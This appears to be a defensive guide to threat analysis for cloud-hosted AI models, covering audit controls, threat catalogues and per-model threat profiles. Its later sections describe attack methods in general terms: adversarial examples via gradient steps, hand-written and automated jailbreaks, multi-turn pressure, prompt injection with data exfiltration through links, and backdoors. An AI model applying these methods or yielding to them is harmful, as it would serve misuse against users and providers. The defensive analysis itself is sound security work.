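# Adversarial threat analysis for AI models hosted in the cloud

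## Hosted models and the duty to analyse threats to each one

Adversarial threat analysis means working out who might attack an AI model, how they would do it and how much harm they could cause, so that the people who run the model can protect it sensibly. A wrong answer is a security problem, rather than a quality problem, when somebody deliberately made the model give it. Security teams have long done this kind of analysis for ordinary software, but AI models need their own version because some attacks on them don't rely on a bug in any program. These attacks exploit what the model learned in training, and often the attacker only has to ask it questions.

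Most organisations that use large AI models send requests over a network to a hosted model, which another company, the provider, runs on cloud machines. The organisation that trained the model is the developer, which may or may not also be the provider. One provider may run many models from several developers, and those models do not all face the same attacks. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that publishes security guidance for cloud computing, has made analysing the attacks on each model a formal requirement. This requirement is MDS-06 in its AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of security measures ("controls") against which auditors can assess a company.

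### From request to answer

Suppose an insurer has built an assistant that summarises claims. When a clerk pastes in a claim letter, the insurer's application adds its own instructions and sends the combined text to the provider's endpoint, the network address where the hosted model receives requests and returns outputs. The request must follow the provider's API (application programming interface), which defines the requests the service accepts, and include a secret key that identifies the insurer's account. A gateway at the endpoint checks the key, counts the request against the account's limit and may run a filter over the text.

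The gateway then passes the request to the serving software, the program that loads and runs the model. A model is stored as a set of files that consist mostly of weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. A large language model has billions of them. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without anyone's permission. The serving software keeps the weights in the memory of GPUs (graphics processing units, chips that do many calculations at once). It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the answer one token at a time. GPUs are expensive, so the software usually handles requests from several customers together and may keep intermediate results for reuse. Customers who share a service or hardware are called tenants. The answer returns by the same route as the request, perhaps through a second filter, and the provider may log part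 of the exchange.

An attacker can act at several points along this route. A customer with a valid key can send any text that the API accepts. Someone without a key can still write the claim letter that the clerk pastes in. Another tenant that shares the chips could also be an attacker. An intruder or a dishonest employee may reach the files that hold the weights, and someone earlier in the supply chain may have tampered with the model before the provider loaded it.

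### Four hosting arrangements

How much each of these people can see and change depends on whose model it is. Four arrangements cover most of the market, and a big cloud company often runs all four at once.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who can change the model | Who can see prompts and outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's own closed model | The provider | The provider | The provider and the customer |
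| Another developer's closed model | The developer, with a copy on the provider's machines | The developer | The provider and the customer; the developer if the contract allows it |
| An open-weight model | Anyone who downloads it | The provider, for the copy it runs; anyone else, for their own copy | The provider and the customer |
| A model that the customer uploads or fine-tunes | The provider's storage; the customer too, if it uploaded the model | The customer, through the files or the training examples it supplies | The customer and, unless special measures prevent it, the provider |

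Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples to fit it to a task. Because of fine-tuning, the fourth arrangement covers quite different cases. A customer that uploads its own files knows exactly what it has given the provider, but the provider may know almost nothing about where those files came from. A customer that fine-tunes a closed model through the provider's API normally never receives the weights, even though its examples change how the model behaves.

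In the second arrangement, neither the developer nor the provider can do a full threat analysis alone. The developer knows how it trained the model and where the safeguards are weak, while the provider controls the machines and knows who sends requests, at what rate and from where. With an open-weight model, the provider has the files and can test them as extensively as it likes, but it may have no contract with the developer and no right to answers about the training data.

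### Threats, vulnerabilities and what the attacker holds

Threats, vulnerabilities and risks are different things, though people often use the words interchangeably. A threat is someone or something that could do harm, together with a way of doing it, such as a rival firm that wants to copy the insurer's fine-tuned model by collecting its answers. A vulnerability is a weakness the threat could exploit, such as an API that lets one account send unlimited queries. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. The same unlimited API is a small risk for a free model that anyone can download, since nobody needs to steal it, but a large risk for a model that was expensive to train.

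Attackers also differ in their access to the model. Black-box attackers see only its inputs and outputs. White-box attackers also have the weights, so they can compute how each change to an input would affect the output, and can test an attack on their own machines for as long as they like before sending any requests to the provider.

Two models behind the same gateway, with the same keys, limits and filters, can face attackers with quite different means, which is one reason to analyse each model separately. An open-weight model has white-box attackers even when its endpoint is tightly guarded, because they can download the same weights elsewhere. A private fine-tune of an open-weight model falls between white-box and black-box, because outsiders have the original weights but not the changes.

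### Five roles in the AI Controls Matrix

Bregkou (2026), in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, counts 247 controls across 18 domains in the current version. Thirteen of the controls belong to the Model Security domain, which gives MDS-06 its prefix. The Alliance divides responsibility for the controls among five roles, which are easy to confuse because four have "provider" in their names.

The Cloud Security Alliance's AICMv1.1 guidelines describe the roles of organisations that provide and use AI services. A cloud service provider delivers the infrastructure that hosts AI systems and controls the machines, storage and network (*AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)*, 2026). A model provider develops, trains and distributes models, whether fine-tuned or trained from scratch (*AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)*, 2026). An orchestrated service provider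 runs the platform layer that connects models to a business's other systems, and decides how requests travel between services and how the platform scales under load (*AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)*, 2026). An application provider maintains the layer that users interact with, and its duties include input validation, API security and user access (*AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)*). An AI customer uses AI services and is responsible for the controls inside its own organisation (*AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)*, 2026).

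One company can hold several of these roles. The insurer is an application provider because it built the assistant, and an AI customer because it buys the use of the model. A company that serves its own closed model from its own data centres is a model provider and a cloud service provider, and probably an orchestrated service provider too. If it hosts another company's closed model, the developer of that model is the model provider. The definition also appears to make a customer who fine-tunes a model the provider of the resulting version, though few insurers would think of themselves as model providers.

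### What MDS-06 and MDS-07 require

MDS-06, "Adversarial Attack Analysis", requires an organisation to define, carry out and evaluate processes and technical measures to "assess adversarial threats specific to each AI model". MDS-07 covers hardening, which means changing a model or the filters around it to make attacks harder. The hardening must address the relevant attacks that the organisation's threat analysis has identified. An organisation that hasn't done the analysis therefore has no findings to guide its hardening, and can only apply the same measures to every model without knowing whether they fit.

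The wording of both controls is the same for every role. What differs is the list of checks for the auditor. For a cloud service provider, the Cloud Security Alliance gives six under MDS-06:

1. Review the network security controls that protect hosted models from adversarial attacks.
2. Assess the intrusion detection and prevention systems that look for AI-related attacks.
3. Verify that the company logs and monitors network traffic for suspicious interaction with the models.
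4. Evaluate the security of the APIs through which customers reach the models.
5. Assess the procedures for responding to attacks that the company detects.
6. Review the procedures for patching vulnerabilities related to such attacks.

The auditor has four more tasks under MDS-07. The first is to examine service-level protections, such as input validation, rate limits and detection of unusual activity. The others are to assess whether monitoring would catch an attack, verify that the company has documented how its infrastructure supports customers' own hardening, and review how the company tests its defences.

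These six checks are worth making, but none of them shows whether the company has analysed the threats to each model. A provider with forty models behind one gateway could pass them all by having firewalls, intrusion detection, traffic logs, guarded APIs, an incident plan and a patching schedule. It could do so without having written anything about how the threats to an open-weight model that reads strangers' e-mails differ from those to a closed model that sorts invoices.

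The gap is only in the checklist. The control itself still covers "each AI model", and the Alliance tells auditors to use professional judgement rather than follow the list mechanically, so a good auditor would ask for the analysis anyway. Other controls have related requirements. Under AIS-04, on secure software development, the auditor of a cloud service provider verifies that the development process includes threat modelling (a structured search for ways to attack a system) specific to AI, although a company without it can offer a documented reason and an alternative. Under MDS-12, the auditor reviews how the company looks for security flaws when it brings open-weight models into its services. But AIS-04 concerns how a company builds applications, and MDS-12 covers only one of the four hosting arrangements.

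### Who does the analysis, then?

The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines suggest that the duty to analyse threats to each hosted model falls mostly on the model provider. Under MDS-06, the auditor of a model provider has nine checks. The second, the one missing from the list for cloud providers, is to verify that the company performs the analysis for each AI model, taking account of its architecture, training data and intended uses. The auditor also reviews how the company looks for vulnerabilities to data poisoning, prompt injection, extraction and evasion, and whether it ranks attacks by technical feasibility, impact and likelihood. The company should have a documented threat model for each system, tests that simulate the highest-ranked attacks, and a process for updating the assessment when the model changes or new techniques appear. The findings should also influence the security controls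 the company builds into the model during development.

Under the Cloud Security Alliance's implementation guidelines, a model provider first studies attackers' known methods, for instance in ATLAS, a public catalogue kept by the American research organisation MITRE. It then lists the possible attacks, for which the guidelines suggest using NIST AI 100-2, a classification from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, as a reference. Next, it tests the model with both black-box and white-box methods and checks its data pipelines for weaknesses that would allow poisoning. Model providers and application providers also both train their security staff, score each vulnerability by likelihood and impact, address the high-risk ones first, report on testing at least once a year, and review the models' security at least every six months.

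The implementation guidelines name three classes of attack: input perturbation (small changes to an input that push the model into a wrong output), model inversion (reconstructing training data from a model's answers) and data poisoning (tampering with the training data). The auditors' list also includes poisoning and evasion, which is roughly the same as input perturbation. But it adds prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material the model reads divert it from what its user or operator wants, and extraction, the recovery of a model's parameters or behaviour from its answers. A company that worked only from the three named examples would therefore miss two classes its auditor will look for. The guidelines do end their list with "etc." and refer readers to NIST for the rest, so the problem is more with the presentation than the substance.

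The model provider's analysis fills only part of the gap, because it deals with the model, and much of what can go wrong with a hosted model depends on where it runs and who shares the machines. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* come closer to covering these threats. They list ten checks under MDS-06, which cover threats from service configuration, scaling, APIs and multiple tenants, as well as coordination with model providers when a threat crosses from the model into its deployment. Yet the Cloud Security Alliance's implementation guidelines for the same role mark both MDS-06 and MDS-07 "Not Applicable". A platform company that follows the implementation guidelines would do nothing under MDS-06, but an auditor would still apply the ten checks.

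For hardening, the stated reason is that robustness training needs access to the weights. It does, but a platform that runs an open-weight model has that access. The first hardening measure in the Cloud Security Alliance's advice to model providers is to write suitable system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before each user's text), which doesn't require access to the weights.

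Threat information may also fail to reach the cloud company hosting a model. One of the nine checks on model providers covers how they share what they learn about threats with those downstream. The Alliance lists orchestrated service providers, application providers and customers as recipients, but not cloud service providers. A cloud company that hosts another developer's closed model should therefore have the contract cover the sharing of threat information.

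STA-05, the matrix's control on shared responsibility, requires an organisation to establish who owns each control. The Cloud Security Alliance has auditors confirm that an application provider has marked every control as its own, inherited from a supplier or left to the customer, with a justification. A cloud company can do the same exercise to establish who owns MDS-06 for each model it hosts. The answer is easy for its own closed model. For an open-weight model with no developer under contract, the host has to do the analysis because nobody else will do it for that deployment. The nine checks for model providers and the ten for orchestrated services are a fair specification of what the host should produce.

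### The UK code and the ETSI standard

The British government published its voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. The code's third principle makes developers and "system operators", the businesses that deploy an AI system within their own infrastructure, responsible for analysing threats and managing risks. Their threat modelling should cover attacks specific to AI, such as data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in the training data). They should review it regularly and repeat it when they add a new setting or configuration option. A developer that finds a threat it cannot resolve has to tell the system operators, so that they can include it in their own threat modelling.

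ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025 and later into a European Standard, EN 304 223. The code and its successors apply threat analysis to the system, whereas MDS-06 applies it to the individual model, so under them a provider could in principle cover several models in one analysis. But the British and European texts are clearer than the matrix about who must do the analysis. A cloud company that deploys a model in its own infrastructure would normally count as a system operator, and it must then do its own threat analysis even if the developer has already done one.

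## Deciding which attacks apply to a given model

A cloud company that lists the threats to one of its models soon has too many. *Threat modeling a machine learning system*, a 2020 post on the security blog Embrace The Red, describes drawing a small demonstration system in Microsoft's threat-modelling tool, which then proposed 96 threats. Engineers often complain that the tool creates too much noise and that its results take too long to review. Much of the work is therefore deciding which attacks to leave out and justifying those decisions.

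The analysis has five steps. Analysts record the facts about the model, list what is worth attacking, and list who would attack it and with what access. They then diagram how data moves through the system, marking where it passes from less trusted parties to more trusted ones. Finally, they decide whether each attack class (a group of attacks with the same aim and method) applies to the model and record why.

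### The facts that change the answer

The fact sheet should begin with whether anyone can download the weights. If they can, theft of the weights no longer applies, but jailbreaks, the inputs that get a model to produce what its safeguards should refuse, become easier to develop. OWASP, a non-profit network of software security specialists, warns in its *AI Security Overview* that even a similar model is enough for attackers to prepare their inputs unnoticed. A private fine-tune of an open-weight model is exposed to both theft and easier jailbreaking, because its changes are worth stealing and the public original is often similar enough to practise on.

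Which attacks apply also depends on the model's input and output types. A model that accepts images is open to evasion through tiny changes to the pixels. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the current edition of the NIST AI 100-2 classification, that image data is continuous, so attackers can calculate directly which small change will help them. A text-only model doesn't face that attack, though it has evasion attacks of its own. Text output brings an older danger, since it may contain a malicious script that runs when the customer's application displays it on a web page. A model that returns only one of ten labels doesn't pose that danger.

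Some APIs return more than the answer. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) includes, among its security-review questions for Microsoft, whether the model returns raw confidence scores that somebody could record and duplicate. Such scores make model inversion easier, because the attacker can search for the input that gets the highest score. The guidance is older than today's chat models, but the question still applies to any API that returns the probabilities of individual tokens. Many newer models also write out their reasoning before they answer. If the API shows that reasoning, a rival can train its own model on it as well as on the answers, which is a richer form of distillation. Hiding the reasoning doesn't rule out distillation, since a rival can still collect the answers.

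If customers can fine-tune the model, they control part of its training data, which adds poisoning and the deliberate removal of safeguards to the attacks that apply. Fine-tuning can also change how carefully the provider has to guard the weights. Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAFE-AI*, a MITRE framework for securing systems that contain AI, that a locally run model that doesn't change while processing sensitive data can't later leak that data as a direct result. If the model does change, its owner has to assume it now contains the data. If an insurer fine-tunes a model on claim letters, the new weights are therefore sensitive even if the original model was free to download.

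A model that uses tools or retrieved documents is also exposed to prompt injection, which is classed in the catalogues as indirect when it arrives in such material. It is hard for a provider to establish whether a model is used this way, because the customer's application often fetches the documents and pastes them into the request. The provider may have no reliable way to tell the user's words from a third party's. It can record what the API permits, such as tool calls, but it can't be sure what each customer has connected. For a general-purpose model, it should assume that some of the text comes from third parties.

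Sharing hardware with other tenants adds side channels, which leak information through things like timing rather than through the model's output. Dedicated hardware removes the side channels between tenants, but an outsider could still learn something from the size and timing of network traffic.

Membership inference applies when the training data is sensitive. OWASP gives the example of a model trained on criminals' histories, where being in the training set reveals that someone is a convicted or alleged criminal. If all the training data is public and harmless, the attack does not apply. For many models the provider won't know, since, as Kressel and colleagues complain, vendors of commercial language models do not describe their enormous training sets well. When a fact is unknown, analysts should keep the attack on the list, because a needless test only takes some time, while an attack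 they wrongly rule out may get no attention until somebody uses it.

If a model has dangerous capabilities, such as real skill at breaking into computers, jailbreaks for serious misuse also apply to it. The developer's own safety tests are the best source of information about these capabilities. If the model is weaker, the provider has to decide how much jailbreaks matter. OWASP gives the example of a user who wants a poison recipe that many other AI systems would also supply, and leaves that decision to each organisation.

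### What is worth attacking, and who would attack it

In its newer guidance on generative AI, Microsoft advises teams to start with assets rather than attacks. It warns that teams often under-protect abstract assets such as the correctness of answers and users' trust in them. A University of Tartu thesis, *Asset-Oriented Threat Analysis for Large Language Model Systems* (2025), also organises its threat model around assets. It lists 13 classes of attack and 24 variants, drawn from 45 earlier sources.

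The assets of a hosted model belong to different people. The weights may belong to the developer, the prompts to customers and the GPU time to the provider, while the training data may include details of people who have no contract with any of them. A provider that lists only its own property will miss most of these assets, so it helps to list each asset with its owner. For the insurer's assistant, the list should also include the accuracy of its summaries, because a claimant could make money from a misleading one.

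The list of attackers should show what each one can control, since this determines which attacks they can carry out. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish control of the training data (with or without its labels), the model, its source code and the inputs it receives in use, as well as query access. An ordinary customer has query access, and one who fine-tunes the model also controls some of the training data. A claimant controls part of one input and may never see the output. An employee who can replace the weights file controls the model. Planting a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger switches on, requires control of the training data, the model or the code, so a customer with only query access can't do it.

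Attackers also differ in skill and money. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report for the American research institute RAND, grade them in five "operational capacity" categories:

| Category | Kind of operation | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professionals looking for easy opportunities | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
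| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | About ten people, several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | About 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | About 1,000 people, years | Up to $1 billion |

The category to plan for depends mostly on how much the model is worth to attackers. No Starch Press' *Practical AI Security* describes a criminal network that set up a fake hotel to get into guests' computers through the Wi-Fi. The operation probably cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, which puts it in OC3, and the criminals thought the payoff was worth the expense. A provider that holds the only copies of an expensive closed model should expect at least that much effort.

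Nevo and colleagues designed the scale for weight theft, and it is less useful for attacks that need only an account. An amateur can spend an evening trying jailbreaks at almost no cost, and a state agency would start with much the same access. For attacks through the API, the access and number of queries an attack needs are more informative than the attacker's category.

AI agents, which are models that carry out many steps on their own, have made the grading less reliable. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for the October release of ATT&CK, its catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems, include AI-enabled techniques and a breach of Mexican government infrastructure in which the attackers used AI. In its categories, RAND assumes that more work requires more people, but an agent can do some of that work for the price of computing time. An attacker with an OC2 budget may therefore be able to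 do some work that used to take a team, such as searching many systems for weaknesses. Agents are less useful for bribing an employee or getting into a building. We can't work out from one breach how many categories an agent moves an attacker up, but it would be unwise in 2026 to rule out an attack only because it takes a lot of painstaking work.

### Data flows and trust boundaries

Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* tells teams to document data flows, trust boundaries and tool permissions while designing a system. A trust boundary is a point where data passes from something the provider trusts less to something it trusts more. In the insurer's case, most of these boundaries are points between request and answer where an attacker could act, such as where the claim letter enters the prompt. Another is where the answer reaches the clerk's browser or a tool that acts on it.

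The diagram should show the system as it actually runs, which may differ from the design documents. For example, the documents may omit a log that stores copies of prompts. Microsoft also advises treating every point where outside data can influence prompts, memory or actions as high-risk by default.

Security teams often work through a diagram like this with STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Sophos' *Unravelling the attack surface of AI systems* applies it to AI. For a hosted model, spoofing could mean using a stolen key, and tampering could mean replacing a weights file. Repudiation means denying an action when there is no log to prove it, and elevation of privilege means gaining unauthorized rights.

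STRIDE works well for the systems around a model but less well for the model itself. Someone attempting a jailbreak has a valid key, sends a request that the API allows and changes no files. Marshall and colleagues fitted such attacks into the older vocabulary by comparing some hostile changes to a model's input to remote elevation of privilege, because the attacker "is now in control of your model". The comparison is defensible, but few people would think of it while looking at a diagram. They also classed membership inference as a privacy issue, not a security one, so a security team that follows their scheme has to make sure someone else handles it.

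Their review questions are less dated. One is whether a third party could build its own front end on the model and use it for harm, as when a partner uses a facial recognition service to make deepfakes. This question is still useful for a provider whose customers serve their own customers.

### Ruling attacks in or out

The OWASP AI Exchange has a decision tree for working out which threats apply to a model. Its questions include whether the model is generative, who trains it, who runs it, whether the system adds documents or standing instructions to the input, and whether the model can trigger actions. Each answer points to threats to consider. For example, evasion applies to classifiers, and indirect prompt injection applies to systems that put untrusted text in a prompt. Resource exhaustion, in which somebody overuses the model until it becomes slow or expensive, always applies.

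The tree also helps rule threats out. An organisation needn't defend against model inversion if its training data isn't sensitive. If its only worry about prompt injection is that company data might leak, the threat remains theoretical as long as the system has no way of sending data to an attacker. But OWASP also explains that a web link in the model's answer can carry data out. Even if a provider offers no e-mail tool, data can still leak this way if a customer's application displays links or images.

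OWASP wrote the tree mainly for organisations that build or use AI applications, and it fits cloud providers less well. Its question about model theft is whether "you" train or fine-tune the model yourself. A provider that hosts another developer's closed model would answer no and skip theft, even though the weights are on its machines. A provider should change this question to whether it holds weights that aren't public. It should also add a question about whether tenants share chips, which the tree doesn't cover.

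The table shows possible verdicts for two models behind the same gateway. One is an open-weight language model that runs on shared GPUs, reads strangers' e-mails and can send replies. The other is a closed image classifier that runs on dedicated hardware and returns a label and a confidence score. The provider trained it on customers' past invoices.

| Attack class | Open-weight e-mail assistant | Closed invoice classifier |
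|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | In: it writes free text | Out: it can return only a label and a score |
| Indirect prompt injection | In: strangers write the e-mails | Out: it does not follow instructions |
| Evasion | In if it filters spam; otherwise out | In: a supplier may gain from a misfiled invoice |
| Weight theft and model extraction | Out: anyone can download the weights | In: the weights are private and the API returns scores |
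| Membership inference | In: nobody has documented the training data | In: it could reveal who trades with whom |
| Poisoning and backdoors | In: the files came from outside | In: customers supplied the training data |
| Side channels between tenants | In: tenants share GPUs | Out: the hardware is dedicated |
| Resource exhaustion | In | In |

Each decision to rule out an attack depends on a fact that could change, so the record should list the changes that would reopen it. For example, if the provider moves the classifier to shared GPUs, someone has to reassess side-channel attacks.

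A lack of access is usually a good reason for ruling out an attack, because the analysts can check it. A lack of motive is a weaker reason. In OWASP's example, a patient who sends in a photograph for a skin diagnosis seems to have no reason to fool the model, but a patient who wants compensation from a restaurant might paint on a rash. The analysts should keep an attack that merely seems unlikely, and can give it a low score later.

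### Where the catalogues differ

A decision tree is quick to use, but NIST AI 100-2, by Vassilev and colleagues, gives more detail about what an attacker needs. It separates predictive AI, such as classifiers, from generative AI, and sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. For predictive AI, the goals are to make the system unavailable, make it give wrong results or extract private information. For generative AI, the report adds misuse, which means getting round the limits on what the model will do for people. An analyst can look up an attack and check whether any attacker on the list meets its preconditions.

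In their NIST report, Vassilev and colleagues use "white-box" for attackers with full knowledge of the system, including its training data. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model but hasn't seen its training data is only "gray-box" in their scheme, although that person can do nearly everything that makes white-box attacks dangerous. An analyst who ruled out white-box attacks because the training data was secret would be making a serious mistake. NIST's web page for the report lists an error on page x, in the index of attack identifiers, so it is safer to check identifiers against the main text.

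MITRE organises its ATLAS catalogue by tactic (what the attacker is trying to achieve at a given stage) and technique (how they try to achieve it). ATLAS covers attacks from reconnaissance to the final damage, and so includes steps that NIST leaves to ordinary cybersecurity. This makes it useful for attacks that combine several steps, such as breaking into a development environment, stealing a model and practising attacks on the copy.

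ATLAS also changes quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) list 66 techniques and 33 case studies in the September 2025 version. By November there were 84 techniques and 42 case studies, according to *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security vendor Vectra AI that cites MITRE's change log. Another version followed in February 2026, and MITRE (2026) described further techniques and case studies in May. Analysts should therefore record which version they used. They also need to keep a dated copy of the OWASP AI Exchange, because its contributors edit it continuously.

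Since September 2025, MITRE has also graded the evidence for each technique. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if security testers have shown it on a realistic system, and "realized" if a real attacker has used it. The grades help a team decide what to look at first, but they aren't a good reason to rule anything out, because attacks that leave few traces, such as copying a model through ordinary queries, may well have happened more often than reported.

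SAFE-AI, by Kressel and colleagues, is used once the relevant threats are known. It links ATLAS threats to security controls in NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue that American federal agencies use. It divides a system into its environment, the AI platform, the model and the data, and requires each risk to be addressed in at least one of them. The same control may need different checks in different parts, so a provider can see which of its teams has to act. MITRE's copy dates from April 2025, when NIST hadn't yet revised its controls for AI, so a team using it now should check for newer NIST guidance.

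None of these catalogues is a complete guide to harmful content. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) compares frameworks and gives NIST partial marks for content safety and ATLAS and OWASP none. Cisco gives itself full marks, so it isn't a neutral judge, but the gap matters for models with dangerous capabilities. The catalogues can help an analyst work out how someone would jailbreak a model, but the provider still has to decide which answers would do serious harm.

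### One analysis for the platform, or one for each model?

A provider with forty models might prefer to do one analysis for all of them. The models share a gateway, a network and a set of filters, and many attacks work on more than one of them. Marshall and colleagues told reviewers to collect news stories about attacks on similar products because many threats "transfer between model types". OWASP's warning about attackers who have only a similar model rests on the same observation. If a jailbreak works on one of the forty, the provider should assume that it might work on the others until somebody has tested them. A team analyzing all the models together is also more likely to notice that a jailbreak affects several of them, whereas forty separate teams might each treat it as their own problem.

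But even when attacks on behaviour transfer between models, the models' other circumstances can differ. The e-mail assistant and the invoice classifier share a gateway, yet they get different verdicts on five of the eight attack classes in the table. A platform-wide analysis would have to either include every threat that applies to any of the models, which brings back the problem of 96 threats, or describe an average model that the provider doesn't run. The harm from an attack that transfers may also differ. The same injected instruction might make one model write a silly summary and another send a customer's files to a stranger.

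Attack transfer is another reason to examine models individually, especially private fine-tunes of public ones. The fact sheet should therefore record the model's close relatives and whether their weights are public, since a general analysis of the platform could easily miss these details.

The sensible compromise is to set a shared baseline and then record how each model differs from it. The provider analyses the shared parts once and gives every model the same basic protections against attacks that nearly all of them face, such as stolen keys and resource exhaustion. SAFE-AI similarly describes "organizational common controls", which several systems share so that each team needn't design its own. Each model then gets its own fact sheet, and the analysts spend their time on the verdicts that differ from the baseline. This should satisfy the MDS-06 requirement to assess threats specific to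 each AI model, provided that someone has actually filled in every sheet.

This can go wrong when a busy team copies the last model's sheet and changes only the name. An auditor could look for this by comparing two very different models and, if their verdicts are the same, asking why. Teams may be tempted to do the same for a new version of a model. OWASP warns that changing a model, prompt, tool or filter threshold can invalidate earlier evidence, so a team can reuse the old sheet for a new version only after someone has checked which facts have changed.

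## Attacks through the model's inputs

Evasion, jailbreaks, prompt injection and resource exhaustion require only a way to get text or an image to the model. The attacker doesn't have to break into the provider's network or access the weights, so a firewall does little to stop these attacks. Their effectiveness varies widely between models, and sometimes between versions of the same model.

### Adversarial examples

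An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. Attackers use such inputs for evasion. Take the invoice classifier, which turns a scanned page into a list of numbers, x, one for the brightness of each pixel, and returns a label. When the provider trained it, a loss function L measured how far the model's output was from the right label, y, and the training adjusted the weights to make that loss small. The attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the image to make the loss large:

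maximise L(f(x + d), y) over all changes d with ‖d‖ ≤ e

Here f is the model, d is the change to the image, and ‖d‖ is the size of that change, for instance the largest change to any single pixel. The limit e keeps the change too small for a person to notice. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) states the problem in this form.

An invisible change can be enough because an image has so many pixels that small effects add up. Suppose a scan has a million pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, and a simple classifier multiplies each one by a weight of 0.001 or −0.001 and adds up the results. An attacker who raises every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01, and lowers every other pixel by the same amount, moves the total by 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 10. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move it by about 0.01. Real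 classifiers are more complicated, but many of them behave roughly like this over small changes.

White-box attackers can compute the gradient, which gives each pixel's effect on the loss, and use it to decide which way to change each pixel. They either take one step of size e or take many small steps, trimming the total change back to the limit after each one. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes both methods and treats the second, projected gradient descent, as the more powerful. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls it the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) ranks it as the strongest white-box attack to date, though it adds that few people were still looking for stronger ones.

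Black-box attackers have to estimate the gradient because they can't calculate it. If the API returns a confidence score, they change a few pixels, send the image again and see whether the score for the right label has fallen. If it returns only a label, they have to search for the point where the label changes, which usually takes more queries. Either way, the provider may notice a stream of nearly identical images. Marshall and colleagues suggested a minimum delay between calls to slow the search.

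A substitute model lets the attacker avoid most of these queries. The attacker trains a classifier on similar invoices, or downloads a public one, uses its gradients to build the adversarial example and sends only the finished image to the provider. Models that learned the same task from similar data tend to rely on similar features, so an attack on one often transfers to another. A delay between calls doesn't help much against an attacker who builds the image offline and needs only one call.

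The severity depends on what the attacker wants. Marshall and colleagues gave a "critical" rating to attacks that produce a label the attacker chose, and a lower rating to attacks that produce any wrong label. They also described inputs that only reduce the model's confidence. If a company has staff check every invoice the model is unsure about, an attacker could use such inputs to overwhelm the staff with false alarms.

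The invoice classifier is most exposed if the provider built it from a public image model, because attackers can use that model as the substitute. Precise confidence scores also increase the risk. Returning only a label forces attackers to make more queries, but it doesn't protect against inputs that were developed on the substitute and also fool the classifier. To fool a text classifier, attackers have to swap or misspell words instead of changing pixels.

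### Jailbreaks

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests by showing them many examples. Refusal is therefore a learned tendency rather than a rule in the software, and it may fail when a request looks unlike any of those examples. The model can often still understand such a request, because it has learned from far more kinds of text than the safety training covered.

Many jailbreaks are written by hand. An attacker may wrap a request in a story, claim some authority, encode the request or ask the model to fill a gap in a fictional document. Other attackers use a program that alters a prompt, checks the model's answer and keeps the changes that helped. If they have the model's weights, the program can also use gradients to choose which words to replace. Because a model's answers are partly random, sending many variations of one request may also work. Attackers can also keep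 pressing over a long conversation. VentureBeat reports that Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI systems, raised its jailbreak success rate against GPT-5.2 from 4.3% to 78.5% by using several turns.

Jailbreaks that an attacker finds on an open-weight model sometimes work on a closed one, because developers train on much of the same public text and use similar methods to teach their models to follow instructions. The closed model may still have filters that the attacker couldn't test against.

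Comparing models fairly requires attacking them all in the same way. Timm, Struppek and colleagues did this for the research organisation FAR.AI in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). They combined 67 techniques into 1,000 random jailbreaks and added 500 that an experienced tester had put together. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five fields, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. In July 2026, 63 of the random jailbreaks were universal against Grok 4.5 and 18 were universal against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. Of the tester's 500 jailbreaks, 385 were universal against Grok and 231 against Gemini. None of the 1,500 was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

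A provider hosting all four models would therefore need quite different jailbreak entries in their threat profiles. The zeros don't show that the last two models are safe, though. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's answers, because they cost too much to run at that scale. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that one such attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, gets past deployed classifiers almost every time. The automatic graders in the FAR.AI study also missed about 24% of the jailbreaks that human reviewers identified, so the counts are probably too low.

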